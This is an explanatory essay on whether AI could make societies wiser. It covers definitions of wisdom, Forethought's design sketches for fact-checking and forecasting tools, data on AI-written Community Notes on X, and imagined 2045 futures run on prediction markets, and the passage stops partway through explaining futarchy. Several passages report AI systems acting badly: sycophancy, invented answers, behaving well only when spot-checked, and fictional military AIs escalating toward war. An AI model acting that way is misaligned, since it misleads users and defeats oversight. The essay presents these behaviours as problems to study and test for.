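# Futures in which AI makes humanity wiser and more truth-seeking

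## What it would mean for AI to make humanity wiser

*Epistemics* refers to how people and societies form, check and correct their beliefs. For most of history, people did this with help from other people, such as teachers, doctors, neighbours, newspapers and courts. People now also use large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) programs behind chatbots, to look things up, digest documents and get advice. These models learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. AI also writes some of what people read. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generated all or part of about 9% of US news articles.

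Researchers disagree about whether AI will leave people thinking better or worse. Optimists hope it will help individuals and governments find the truth more easily and make large decisions less foolishly. Pessimists expect people to lose the habit of thinking, or to split into groups that accept different facts. Both camps use the word "wiser" loosely, which accounts for some of their disagreement.

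### Intelligence, knowledge, truth-seeking and wisdom

Suppose a government wants to house forty thousand people on cheap land beside a river. Its engineers build an excellent model of the river, which takes intelligence, meaning skill at solving a given problem. The model correctly predicts that the plain will flood badly about once in thirty years, so the government now has knowledge. It also showed truth-seeking, which means trying to find out what is true even when the answer is unwelcome, because it ordered the survey although ministers hoped for a different result. Then it builds on the plain anyway, because the land is cheap and the election is in spring. A better model of the river would not have helped, because the government lacked wisdom, which is good judgement about what to aim for and how to avoid large mistakes.

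In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt defines wisdom roughly as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. His example of something smart but unwise is a plan whose clever steps each follow well from the one before, but which strays from its original goal and ends up working against it.

Psychologists have a fuller account of wisdom. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) argues that wisdom deals with intractable problems, which analysis alone cannot settle. This is why drawing on life experience strikes people as wise, while solving a tricky integral does not. A problem may be intractable because the values at stake have no common scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, or because the choice will change what the chooser wants. The flood plain problem is intractable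 for at least the first reason, since homes now and lives later cannot be measured on one scale.

On this account, people cope with such problems by using two layers of strategy. The lower layer consists of rules of thumb and stories about what causes what. People use the upper layer, which psychologists call metacognition, to manage the lower one by looking for missing information, choosing between conflicting rules, and rejecting results that make no sense. In one example, a world-class cardiologist could follow either "trust your judgment" or "trust knowledgeable experts", both sound rules. She consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better.

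Definitions of wisdom differ on whether it includes morality. Several of the theories that Johnson and colleagues review include concern for the common good, and one model intended to capture the consensus includes the pursuit of truth as well. Cotton-Barratt's definition requires less, and a shrewd tyrant might meet it. It is easier to test, but someone still has to decide what counts as an error. Regret is a fair first approximation, and Cotton-Barratt uses it when he describes unwise actions as ones that people later wish they had not taken.

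One reason to expect AI's intelligence to outpace its wisdom is that AI training depends heavily on feedback, which is harder to get on questions that call for wisdom. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay by Lukas Finnveden for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares building technology with understanding the world. People who build technology usually get quick, clear feedback, such as a program crashing, and they can use precise mathematical models and work on parts separately. People who want to understand a policy have to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias, and it may take thirty years to learn whether a housing policy worked. Johnson and colleagues thought that AI's wisdom already lagged behind its intelligence, and pointed to models that invented answers when they should have admitted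 ignorance. That evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and will soon be out of date, but the argument about feedback should hold for longer.

At least one leading AI company makes a similar distinction. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, attributes most foreseeable AI failures to bad values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions.

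### Wiser people, or wise machines that people obey

AI could improve decisions in two ways. People might use it to reason better, and notice when it makes mistakes. Or they might rely on its judgement and simply do what it recommends. Both could lead to the same decision, such as not building on a flood plain.

These futures are harder to tell apart than they look, because everyone already takes most of what they know on trust. Nobody can check all of medicine, and Johnson and colleagues count deferring to people who know more, when appropriate, as part of wisdom. So deference seems to be a problem only when people can no longer tell a good adviser from a bad one, or can't change advisers.

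*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, an entry in Cotton-Barratt's competition, argues that wisdom in the everyday sense is a form of intuition, easy to communicate and hard to justify, so a listener has to take it on faith. But people need to check the reasons behind whatever the first very capable AIs propose. The essay therefore favors AIs that reason carefully in the open over ones that offer wise sayings.

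Johnson and colleagues expect wisdom to make AI *easier* to check, since a system that monitors its own strategies could report on them. But they concede that human accounts of why we did something may be stories we put together afterwards. If machine accounts are like that too, an explanation can be useful without being the actual reason, and the essay's objection stands.

Marchal and colleagues suggest that an AI system should be able to state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold, which gives users some way to detect its mistakes. They also want the system to support people's reasoning even when it could replace that reasoning. Given a page of rough notes, for example, it might ask the writer what she thinks of the structure before offering to turn them into an essay. They admit that users may find such prompting pedantic. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat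 people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and the writer may well decide that she wants the AI to write the essay.

### Raising the floor and raising the ceiling

*Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, an October 2025 talk by the head of Elicit, which makes AI tools for reading scientific literature, also distinguishes two ways a society can get wiser: raising the floor and raising the ceiling. Raising the floor means making everyone better at reasoning. Labels on social-media accounts showing how well their past claims had held up would help a little. Raising the ceiling means improving the best understanding beyond what any human can now achieve. The talk's example is a think tank that wants to know what will happen in Kenya. Its staff list social, technological and economic factors, break each into parts, and estimate how likely each part is and how it would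 affect the outcome. People tire of this quickly, but a machine can keep working through the list.

Which of the two matters more depends on who is deciding. The ministry by the river already had a superb forecast, so a higher ceiling would not have helped, while house-buyers who could read a flood map might have stopped the project by refusing to buy. When a handful of officials decide something in secret over a weekend, the public's reasoning has little effect. A separate Forethought essay on AI and epistemics leaves open which good outcomes need which kind of improvement. Finnveden's essay for Forethought argues that if AI makes some people's judgement much more powerful, companies, governments and opposition parties should get that AI at about the same time, so that they can check one another.

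### How AI could help

The simplest mechanism is that AI could make thinking faster and cheaper. Forethought expects AI to think far faster and more cheaply than people, which would make it feasible to answer some questions that now take too many people too long. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden suggests more specifically that societies can already converge on a question when the evidence is overwhelming, and that AI could produce overwhelming evidence on much harder questions. This assumes that people lack evidence, which is sometimes true, but the ministers by the river already had plenty of it.

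Forethought notes that knowledge also spreads slowly outside expert communities, and that an AI system familiar with the literature of two fields could carry findings between them at once. For example, a finding about river silt may matter a great deal to an insurer who will never read a hydrology journal.

AI could also help with clerical work. In a comment on Forethought's essay, a reader argued that most of the practical work in collective epistemics is checking where a claim came from, what it rests on, what the best arguments on each side are, and whose testimony deserves less weight. On this view, AI helps less through brilliant insights than by doing large amounts of tedious checking. For example, a checker might trace a newspaper's figure for flood losses to a press release, then to a report, and finally to a survey of two hundred households in a different valley. Any careful person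 could do this in an afternoon, but almost nobody does, whereas an AI system could do it for every figure in the paper. The same reader suspected that motivation was the bigger problem, since people who feel threatened look for allies before they look for accuracy, and making checking easier does not obviously change that.

The least obvious mechanism concerns honesty. Finnveden thinks people could become far more confident of an AI system's motives than they usually are of another person's. Developers control what an AI system has seen, so they can hold back a set of questions, test whether the system infers the right answers, then change the training and try again. Nobody can rerun a human expert's education this way. Forecasting suits this method because a tester can train a model only on text from before some date, then ask it what happened next. The results also show whether the model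 is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the things it calls 70% likely happen.

His later essay for Forethought lists checks on honesty in conversation. Evaluators could look for contradictions between a model's answers to different audiences. They could ask pairs of questions that differ only in their political or commercial implications, and see whether the answer to one is evasive. They could also quiz people on a subject after they have talked with the model about related matters. If they do systematically worse, the model's answers are probably misleading them, even if every sentence was true.

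Finnveden states several limits to this. In some cases, justified confidence in an AI system's motives will require significant progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. A system might behave well wherever people can spot-check it and still act against them later. Ethics and much of philosophy also lack known answers against which to check a system's conclusions. Finnveden is optimistic that methods that work on checkable questions will also work on uncheckable ones, though it is hard to see what experiment would confirm that. Marchal and colleagues add that AI agents do not yet fully seek truth. They pursue accuracy mainly because training rewards it, and they do not look for evidence against their existing views on their own.

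### Fact-checking, forecasting and advice

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers these mechanisms during an intelligence explosion, when they might matter most. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs once AI systems do most of the work of building better ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people think and parliaments act about as slowly as they do now. They expect AI's effect on reasoning to be mixed but positive overall.

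They think fact-checking has enough facts but struggles to persuade. People hold on to politically important views after a correction, and few use or trust fact-checking organisations in the first place. They think Community Notes, which lets users of X attach context to posts, works better, largely because it quickly puts a written explanation next to a viral claim. AI could do this faster and for far more claims, and could earn trust through its record or through users' votes. It could also check arguments, and unlike a human opponent, it would not lose patience.

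Writing in early 2025, when experts still forecast better than AI, they expected later systems to outperform the best human forecasters. They hoped that a long record of good forecasts would earn a system trust on controversial questions where nobody can verify the answer. They also imagined AI advisers that anticipate a policy's effects, draft better regulations, identify laws to repeal, and eventually match or beat people at ethics and large-scale strategy.

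MacAskill and Moorhouse first warn that persuasive AI will have plenty of buyers. By their figures, perhaps ten billion dollars a year goes to propaganda and hundreds of billions to digital advertising. AI could also search for ideas that spread well whether or not they are true. People might respond by distrusting every argument they meet, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that they would then reject good advice along with the lies, including wise advice from AI. Timing may make things worse, because AI that can disrupt a society's reasoning might well arrive before AI that can help to govern the disruption.

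The weakest part of their hopeful case is probably the assumption that users will prefer honest and reliable models, so that competition will favour them. They also observe that government officials choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology. Buyers like that would reward sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The market argument looks reasonable for tax advice, where the buyer soon suffers from a mistake, but less so for politics, where mistakes often harm someone else.

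### Wiser, more foolish or fragmented

Three broad outcomes are possible. They need definitions that an outsider could apply, since people in all three might feel well informed.

A society has become *wiser* if its members' beliefs on checkable questions are more accurate and better calibrated than before, if it corrects its errors sooner, and if it makes fewer large mistakes that it could have avoided using the evidence it had. Forethought uses the term "epistemic flourishing" for a state in which finding the truth is easier than lying and most people's picture of the world is roughly right. This term covers beliefs but not decisions. A society whose forecasts improve every year is better informed, but it isn't wiser if it keeps building towns on flood plains.

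A society has become *more foolish* if its accuracy falls, its errors last longer, or its decisions get worse even as its tools improve. Marchal and colleagues worry about a monoculture, in which most people rely on AI agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives, and everyone comes to frame problems in the same way. Such a society could be calm and unanimous but still wrong. A telling sign would be that nobody can check claims when the tools fail.

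A society has *fragmented* if groups within it move apart on matters of fact and new evidence does not bring them back together. For example, people on opposite banks of a river might disagree about whether it flooded last year and share no source that could settle the matter. Disagreements over values and ongoing scientific disputes do not count as fragmentation. Finnveden describes one way fragmentation could happen, in which people ask their AI assistants to protect them from views they find reprehensible, some of which may be correct, and so never change their minds. Gooen (2025), in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, imagines AI helping people keep false beliefs indefinitely. Epistemic lock-in is a state in which nothing can correct people's beliefs any longer, because the tools they trust keep confirming them.

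Researchers could track much of this by asking different groups the same factual questions every year and scoring the answers. Judgement is harder to score, because how a decision turns out depends partly on luck. Marchal and colleagues call measuring collective epistemic health an open problem, and they warn that a loss of skill may take years to show.

Some societies would be wiser by one definition but not by another. Forethought raises the possibility that an elite keeps excellent information for itself and deliberately keeps everyone else confused. The elite would be better informed than before, and everyone else worse informed. If the elite governed competently, the society would be wiser as measured by disasters avoided but more foolish as measured by what its people believed.

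## Forethought's picture of a more sensible world

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces the fullest recent picture of a society that uses AI to reason well. It first describes a world where people build advanced AI with little idea of where it leads, like astronauts who land on an unknown planet and open the airlock to see whether there is air. If these people survive, it is by luck. In the more sensible world, people notice how little they know and use AI to build tools for thinking and coordinating before they go much further. They may still disagree deeply about values, and they might still fail, but only because the problem was too hard for anyone, not because they made a mistake they could have foreseen.

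The series sketches nineteen tools. Several are for negotiating or verifying agreements. Those most relevant to truth and judgement help people check what they read, make personal decisions, or anticipate future events.

### Tools for checking claims

The simplest proposal, from the collective epistemics part of Forethought's *Design Sketches* series (2025), would extend notes like X's Community Notes to the whole web. Someone reading an article that blames a data centre for dirty water would see a small card beside the claim, explaining that farms had polluted the water and linking to a longer report. One AI model would write the card, and another, trained on how readers reacted to earlier cards, would predict whether a broad range of readers would find it helpful, so the card could appear before anyone had voted. Forethought estimates a cost of roughly one to ten cents for a tweet-length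 post, which is trivial if thousands of people read it.

The prediction step deserves some suspicion. Doubters take a note on X seriously because people who usually disagree with each other approved it, and a forecast that they would approve is less convincing.

*Rhetoric highlighting* would catch smaller faults. The software would split a text into its claims, including implied ones, retrieve the passages it cites, and look for problems such as selective quotation, insinuation and misleading statistics. It would underline the worst cases and attach a one-line explanation to each. Writers could also run it on their own drafts, like a spelling checker. It costs more than notes because the software must process every sentence. Forethought assumes five model calls per sentence, so an hour's reading would use three million tokens (the word fragments that AI companies bill for) and cost anywhere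 from one dollar to hundreds. Journalists, peer reviewers and legislative staff would therefore probably use it first. Emotional language is harder to judge than misquotation, which software can check by comparing the claim with its source. A flood victim's furious account may be accurate in every detail, and a tool that treated anger as manipulation would put the victim at a disadvantage to someone who lies calmly.

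*Reliability tracking* would rate public figures on their past statements. A system would collect a person's statements, sort a sample into factual claims, predictions and promises, and then check the claims against primary sources, the predictions against events, and the promises against what the person did. Readers would see a separate rating for each type, perhaps with a warning that a chief executive is reliable on engineering but not on delivery dates. Forethought thinks this is more or less feasible already, at a cost of between a few cents and a few hundred dollars per person. It expects lawsuits, and it expects people to game the ratings by saying only bland things or deleting predictions that turned out wrong, so it suggests tracking both behaviors. For controversial subjects, its best guess is that users could choose which sources to trust, or that the tool could mark the subject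 as disputed. Letting users choose seems to give up much of the benefit, because people who trust different sources would get different ratings of the same politician, and each would take their rating as confirmation of what they already believed.

The sketch also proposes tests of AI systems, which Forethought calls *epistemic virtue evals*. In its flip tests, which are much like the paired questions Finnveden suggests, the tester swaps the company or political side involved to expose a bias towards the model's own developer, or swaps the user's stated opinion to expose sycophancy. To test calibration, testers would use scoring rules that give a model its best average score when it states the probability it actually assigns. A "pedantic mode" test would extract every claim that a careful reader could attribute to an answer and check each one, so that a model loses marks for sentences that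 are true only on a generous reading. Few people would look up the results, but the hope is that developers would train towards whatever journalists and rivals can measure. Because this also encourages developers to train for the test, Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time.

*Provenance tracing* is the most ambitious of these tools. It would break documents into single claims and trace each one through its citations to the original data or to somebody's judgement. It would also score the sources and detect circular citations, such as three reports that cite one another when none has any data. A reader could tap on a claim to see the whole chain. AI answers without sources would count as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to make their systems show sources. However, errors accumulate along the chain. If software reads each link correctly 95% of the time,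 it gets a whole chain of ten links right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and a diagram that looks authoritative but contains a mistake may mislead people more than no diagram.

### Angels on the shoulder, and scenarios on demand

All of that concerns other people's statements. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) on "angels-on-the-shoulder" discusses people's own choices and the gap between how well they could decide and how well they actually decide.

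Some of these angels would help choose what a person reads and learns. A recommender would ask a few days later whether an article had been worth the time, and learn from the answer instead of from clicks. A tutor would build a course around the gaps in someone's knowledge. Other angels would help people make decisions. A briefing system would gather the background, identify who has a stake, and set out the options with their uncertainties marked. A reflection coach would mostly listen and ask questions, pushing back now and then. The most intrusive is the guardian angel, which would watch a person's messages and documents and step in when they are about to do something they may regret. Forethought suggests starting with a guard for angry emails, which would offer to hold a message until its writer had cooled down.

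The sketch describes several things that could go wrong. Closely related products, which it calls "fallen angels", would manipulate people or restrict their choices, and users might have trouble telling them from the helpful ones. A guardian angel that interrupts too often is annoying, so it has to be very reliable before anyone will put up with it. The people who most need a reflection coach, including powerful people in governments and AI companies, may be the least willing to use one. Someone can also make a decision he fully endorses that is bad for everyone else.

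A separate proposal, *Guardian Angels*, would have each user's model imitate that user's personality, values and preferences, so that its goals nearly match the user's. This might make the model loyal, but a model that copies someone's judgement would presumably also copy their blind spots, which an angel in Forethought's sense is supposed to catch.

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes tools that would give organisations forecasts on request, automated analysis of public information about what powerful actors are doing, and scenario planning on demand. Planners now run scenario exercises as workshops, which are slow and expensive. In the automated version, a ministry might ask what would happen if it banned building on a flood plain. The system would identify the main actors, such as landowners, insurers and house-buyers, and have a model play each of them.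 Another model, acting as game master, would determine what followed from their moves. After hundreds of runs, the system would report how often each outcome occurred and at which points a small change had led to a different one.

Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Planners could test the method on historical episodes, using models trained only on data from before the starting date, but a set of coherent stories can still miss what drives events. Running more simulations doesn't solve this, because if the game master underestimates how hard landowners will fight, it does so in all five hundred runs, and the final percentages contain the same mistake. Forethought also worries that schemers could use such tools to plan, and that if foresight improves with computing power, the richest actors could buy the most foresight and use it to stay ahead. Its best guess is that the tools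 would do more good than harm, especially if many people have them, but it calls this a judgement worth revisiting.

### When honesty pays

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing what people are willing to say in public, and less from informing each reader a little better. If people know a lie will make them look bad, they have a reason not to tell it.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a politician gains 10 from a lie whether or not anyone exposes it, and loses 40 if someone does. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the lie is worth 10 − 40*p* to her on average, so she gains from lying only if *p* is below 25%. When checking a claim takes an afternoon, people check one claim in twenty, and a check exposes a lie four times out of five. The chance of exposure is then 4%, and the lie is worth 8.4. If AI makes checking so quick that people check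 half of all claims, the chance rises to 40% and the same lie is worth −6.

She may respond by deceiving more subtly, for example by quoting a true figure from a misleading year. If a check catches this only two times in five, the chance of exposure drops to 20%, and deception becomes worthwhile again, with an average gain of 2. But a half-truth usually achieves less than an outright lie. If it gains her 6 instead of 10, she loses 2 on average even with a 20% chance of exposure. So easy checking can help even when there are still many ways to mislead people without lying outright.

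If the tool also wrongly labels honest statements as lies with probability *q*, she loses 40*q* on average by being honest, so lying leaves her worse off than honesty only when *p* exceeds *q* by more than 25 percentage points. She would be better off lying if the tool caught 40% of lies but also flagged 20% of true statements.

The penalty of 40 depends on how honest everyone else is. A proven lie can end a career where people expect honesty, but where everybody lies the penalty might be only 8, and then lying is worthwhile even if exposure is certain. This is why Forethought describes two stable situations, which it compares to high and low levels of corruption. In a *high-honesty equilibrium*, honesty is usually the best policy, most public information is reliable, and a suspected lie is unusual enough that someone will bother to investigate it. In a *low-honesty equilibrium*, lies are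 unremarkable, the penalties are small, and most people can't tell what to trust. AI tools mainly affect the chance of exposure. Getting people to care enough to punish exposed lies is a different problem, and probably a harder one.

Forethought prefers the honest equilibrium partly for safety. It thinks ambitious people would find it harder to gather power by manipulating others, and that a society would more easily notice when it was risking catastrophe.

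### What exists, and what AI note writers have achieved

Forethought published the sketches between December 2025 and February 2026. It reported that there were early prototypes of reliability trackers and early software for assessing rhetoric, though nobody had yet built this software smoothly into ordinary reading. People already used general chatbots for briefings and for something like reflection coaching, and AI forecasters were comparable to strong human ones. Basic scenario planning looked achievable, while full provenance tracing was still only a design.

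Community Notes, which X started as a pilot in January 2021, has gone furthest. Volunteers propose notes and rate them, and a note appears under a post only if raters who normally disagree find it helpful. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the algorithm uses past ratings to estimate a number for each rater, and that in practice this number tracks left and right in politics. The algorithm scores a note higher when raters with different numbers find it helpful.

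Notes seem to work when they appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers on the Community Notes team, cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note was added and another in which a note roughly doubled the odds that the post's author would delete it. In a third study, 97% of a sample of notes about Covid vaccines were judged entirely accurate.

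Since September 2025, X has let the public run AI programs that propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. The largest program is X's Community Writer. It takes posts that users have flagged, predicts which could earn a note, and has two versions of the Grok model research the post and write drafts. Other models discard weak drafts, and the program withdraws notes that get bad early ratings. In June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human-written proposal. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in about a year.

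These figures measure output. To assess quality, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Among raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored somewhat higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. X displayed a smaller share of the AI's notes, 13% against 18% for the human notes, but the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, while people could write a note as soon as they saw it. Late notes collect fewer ratings, which lowers their score.

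Individual ratings also favored the AI notes, with centrist raters scoring them about ten percentage points higher than human ones. In one version of the model, the gap was about as large among left-leaning raters but only about one point among right-leaning raters, so the claim of broad appeal across the political spectrum needs some care. Raters praised the AI's sources and neutral language, but they were also more likely to mark its notes as unnecessary (37% against 26%), often because it had corrected a joke. They marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often. The AI's advantage seems to lie in tone and sourcing, and the study does not establish that its notes were more accurate.

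A wider survey, R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, found a result more favorable to AI. In seven months of data up to March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. But the survey compared all notes, including human notes on obscure posts that few people would ever rate, while AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged. Its more useful finding is that each displayed AI note took 304 ratings, compared with 908 for each displayed human note. Verdicts took about six hours for both kinds of note.

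Human attention is now the bottleneck, because AI can write as many notes as anyone wants but people still have to read them. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that 88% of notes never get enough ratings for a verdict, a share that has hardly changed in three years. X has tried to use volunteers' time better with Collaborative Notes, launched in February 2026. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how Grok writes a first draft and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions. According to Mehrotra (2026), in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted*, X has also been working on alerts for people who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later gets a note. These alerts could reach people who saw the claim during the six hours before the correction.

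The scheme's founders wanted to take decisions about misinformation away from the company. DiResta found that six accounts run by X wrote more than 90% of the AI notes in September 2026 and 55% of all the notes that X displayed. So X's choices about what Grok writes now shape most of what the volunteers approve. The volunteers can still veto notes, and X's engineers say their program uses only the public interface. But X can run its models at a scale that an unpaid outsider could hardly afford. In June its accounts generated about 240,000 drafts, of which about 3,600 became displayed notes.

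Consensus also fails on the subjects where lies are most tempting. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a viral rumour of a rigged count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, which began when an influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press website as it was updating its totals. The agency, the governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the story. People and AI programs submitted notes, but the raters approved none of them. By the calculation above, a politician whose supporters will never approve a correction faces almost no chance of exposure through this channel, however easy checking becomes. DiResta's own bot also often had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an election official had already published, because many state and local government websites block automated visitors.

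Other platforms have copied the idea, including Meta, which ended professional fact-checking in the United States and introduced its own Community Notes. The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote under the new system. Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed the results in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* and concluded that amateurs behave differently from professionals. The amateurs added notes to politicians' posts, but some of those notes were not fact-checks.

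### Why good or bad thinking might feed on itself

Community Notes has improved gradually and run into limits. Forethought's essay on "the good, the bad and the ugly" of AI and epistemics argues that AI's broader effects on how people reason may not stay this moderate, because good and bad reasoning can each reinforce themselves. People with good information and sound reasoning are better at recognising which tools and sources to trust, so they choose better ones and their reasoning improves further. Those with badly mistaken beliefs will choose badly, and may reject the sources that could correct them. The essay's examples are the Scientific Revolution, in which better methods helped people find better methods, and cults that cut their members off from doubting relatives.

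AI adds feedback loops of its own. Developers train models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. Users also learn what to expect from early products, which affects what they buy later. The training loop may be the weaker of the two, since developers can filter their data and test the results. The market loop has no such control, because customers used to flattery may prefer it.

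Forethought's related essay *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes a version of the market loop called trust lock-in. A mediocre tool arrives first, people come to rely on it, and it keeps recommending itself over better rivals. Forethought expects AI to soon do much of the work of building such tools, so the main difficulty will shift from making good tools to getting people to trust the right ones. The essay recommends open systems that outsiders can audit. Community Notes has a mild version of this loop. AI writers with good records earn larger quotas and live data on ratings, which help them keep their lead. This is sensible quality control, but it also makes it harder for newcomers to compete.

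Two forces have limited such loops in the past: the effort they take and people's ability to adapt. Propagandists need helpers, and the more they distort, the more opponents they provoke and the fewer people will help them. Good epistemics also takes effort to maintain, and people neglect it when things are going well. Adaptation limits the loops too, because liars become subtler as people get better at spotting lies, and people respond to a spread of lies by trusting less and inventing new ways of checking.

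Forethought thinks AI could weaken both the dependence on willing helpers and society's ability to adapt. Machines can replace the helpers, which makes it much easier to keep pushing in the same direction. This seems the strongest part of the argument, because a regime that can do without thousands of censors and writers doesn't have to worry that they will refuse. Courts, schools and newspapers took decades to adjust to earlier media, and they may have less time to adjust to AI.

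There are also limits to how much epistemics can improve or decline. Some questions are too complex or uncertain for anyone to answer, though Forethought would be surprised if people were already near the upper limit. People also aren't infinitely suggestible, because they can look out of the window or find out what people in other countries believe. That protection gets weaker if they do most of their looking through AI.

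The essay ends by describing two possible worlds. In the clearer one, which comes close to epistemic flourishing, people basically understand what is going on. They still can't predict everything, and some have better tools than others. But it is easy to check a claim and difficult to deceive the public, and specialists' knowledge reaches whoever needs it. Governments make subtler decisions, far faster than they do now. In the darker world, nobody can really work out what is happening. Persuasive rubbish is everywhere, and people retreat into bubbles run by their AI systems, where they rarely meet an outside view. Companies and countries with a lot of computing power can easily distract everyone else from awkward facts. Their own judgement gets worse too, because their AI systems learn from the same polluted information.

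Forethought thinks things could go either way, so early choices about which tools to build and who adopts them could matter a great deal. In a footnote, it suggests that the runaway effect may be stronger in the bad direction, and gives a simple story for each direction. In the bad story, people drift into AI bubbles that largely match those of their colleagues, so their institutions absorb the same distortions without deciding to, and regulators respond too late. In the good story, people start using provenance tracing and rhetoric highlighting by default. Politicians adapt with slyer language, but they can't easily fake a chain of sources, so readers are still much better off.

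For the bad story to come true, institutions only have to react slowly, as they generally do. The good story requires people to use a technology that still favours the honest side after dishonest people have adapted to it. Forethought has not explored this asymmetry in depth and calls for more work on it.

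## Imagined societies governed by forecasts, and what AI forecasters can do

Forethought's hopeful story is about readers and politicians, but other writers have imagined whole governments that run on forecasts. One of the most detailed attempts is "Peace Through Prophecy", by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, which won a second prize in a 2022 contest about life in 2045 run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The institute later made a podcast series about the winners, *Imagine A World* (2023), and opened it with this entry.

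### How "Peace Through Prophecy" reaches 2045

The story begins in 2024, when China's government encourages local officials to automate administration with AI. Most provinces stop at online services like Estonia's. A few go further and let AI economic models set some of their taxes, have AI research assistants weigh the costs and benefits of policies, or combine AI with *prediction markets*, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. The experiments go better than anyone expected, and governments end up competing to govern well.

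By 2045 the US Congress no longer passes laws or budgets directly. Americans still elect representatives, but those representatives spend their time arguing over an index that combines measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP. Traders bet on whether each proposed law would raise or lower the index. A law with a positive forecast passes automatically if it is easy to understand and respects people's rights.

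Military AI develops over the same years with much less care. In the 2030s governments hurry to nationalise the leading AI laboratories and pay little attention to alignment. The Flash Crash War follows in 2038. AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea react to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending more aggressive deployments, which the other side's systems then treat as threats. For about a day China and the United States both wrongly believe that an invasion has begun, until high-level talks end the panic. None of the AI systems had war as a goal. The name recalls the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow.

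The scare makes AI safety the top priority of every major government. Under the Delhi Accords of 2040, these governments merge the leading AI projects into one international programme to solve alignment, control chip supply, and suppress advanced research anywhere else. Five years later, the public can use near-human AI over the internet, but the hardware and code stay under guard, and researchers are cautiously testing systems slightly more capable than people.

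Wagner offered this partly as an alternative to a plan common among people who worry about AI, which is to build one well-behaved superintelligence first and use it to stop anybody from building a dangerous one. That plan requires little of governments, while Wagner's depends on them reacting sensibly to a near-disaster. He thinks they failed to do that with Covid, so he includes fourteen years of reform before 2038 to explain why they succeed this time. In the story, prediction markets and AI policy analysts quickly identify alignment as the problem, and the reformed governments act on the advice.

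The scenario's weakest assumption is that superhuman AI arrives a few years after the Accords. Wagner concedes that improving government is slow and might help a great deal by 2070 but very little by 2030.

### Why the endings are happy

The Future of Life Institute offered more than $100,000 in contest prizes for a "plausible, aspirational future" that included artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Entrants had to explain how humanity in 2045 is neither extinct nor living in a dystopia, and has averted climate disaster and major wars. The Flash Crash War could therefore bring two superpowers close to war, but the rules did not allow it to become an actual war.

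Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* reports about 150 entries and twenty finalists. The entries show that people can imagine routes to a good future, but they aren't evidence of how likely any route is, because the organisers accepted only hopeful endings.

In Wagner's story, humanity "lucks out" by accidentally starting a revolution in government, and he does not think the real world will be so lucky. He also suspects that even the cooperative and capable world he invented might fail to solve alignment. One of his main reasons for hope is that he believes institutions could become far better than they are, but he thinks people would have to work for it.

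"Cities of Orare" imagines a similar society. It won another contest for inspiring visions, the 2045 challenge of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. The institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* describes how AI-powered prediction markets called Orare spread across Africa and then the world, strengthen liberal democracy, and improve health and the distribution of wealth. The two worlds use much the same methods, but the markets in "Cities of Orare" decentralise government, while better local government in "Peace Through Prophecy" eventually leads to an international authority with tight control over the most important technology on earth.

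Both stories assume that the forecasts are good and that governments act on them. People have debated for decades how such a system would work and can now measure some parts of it, so we don't have to judge either assumption by taste alone.

### Futarchy, step by step

Wagner's American system is a form of *futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to vote on goals and use prediction markets to choose the policies that would meet them.

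Suppose the welfare index stands at 100 today, and Congress is considering a law that would open a flood plain to housing. An exchange opens two markets on where the index will be in five years. A contract in the first market pays one dollar per index point, but only if the law passes. If the law fails, the exchange cancels all trades in that market and returns the money. The second market does the reverse, paying if the law fails and canceling trades if it passes.

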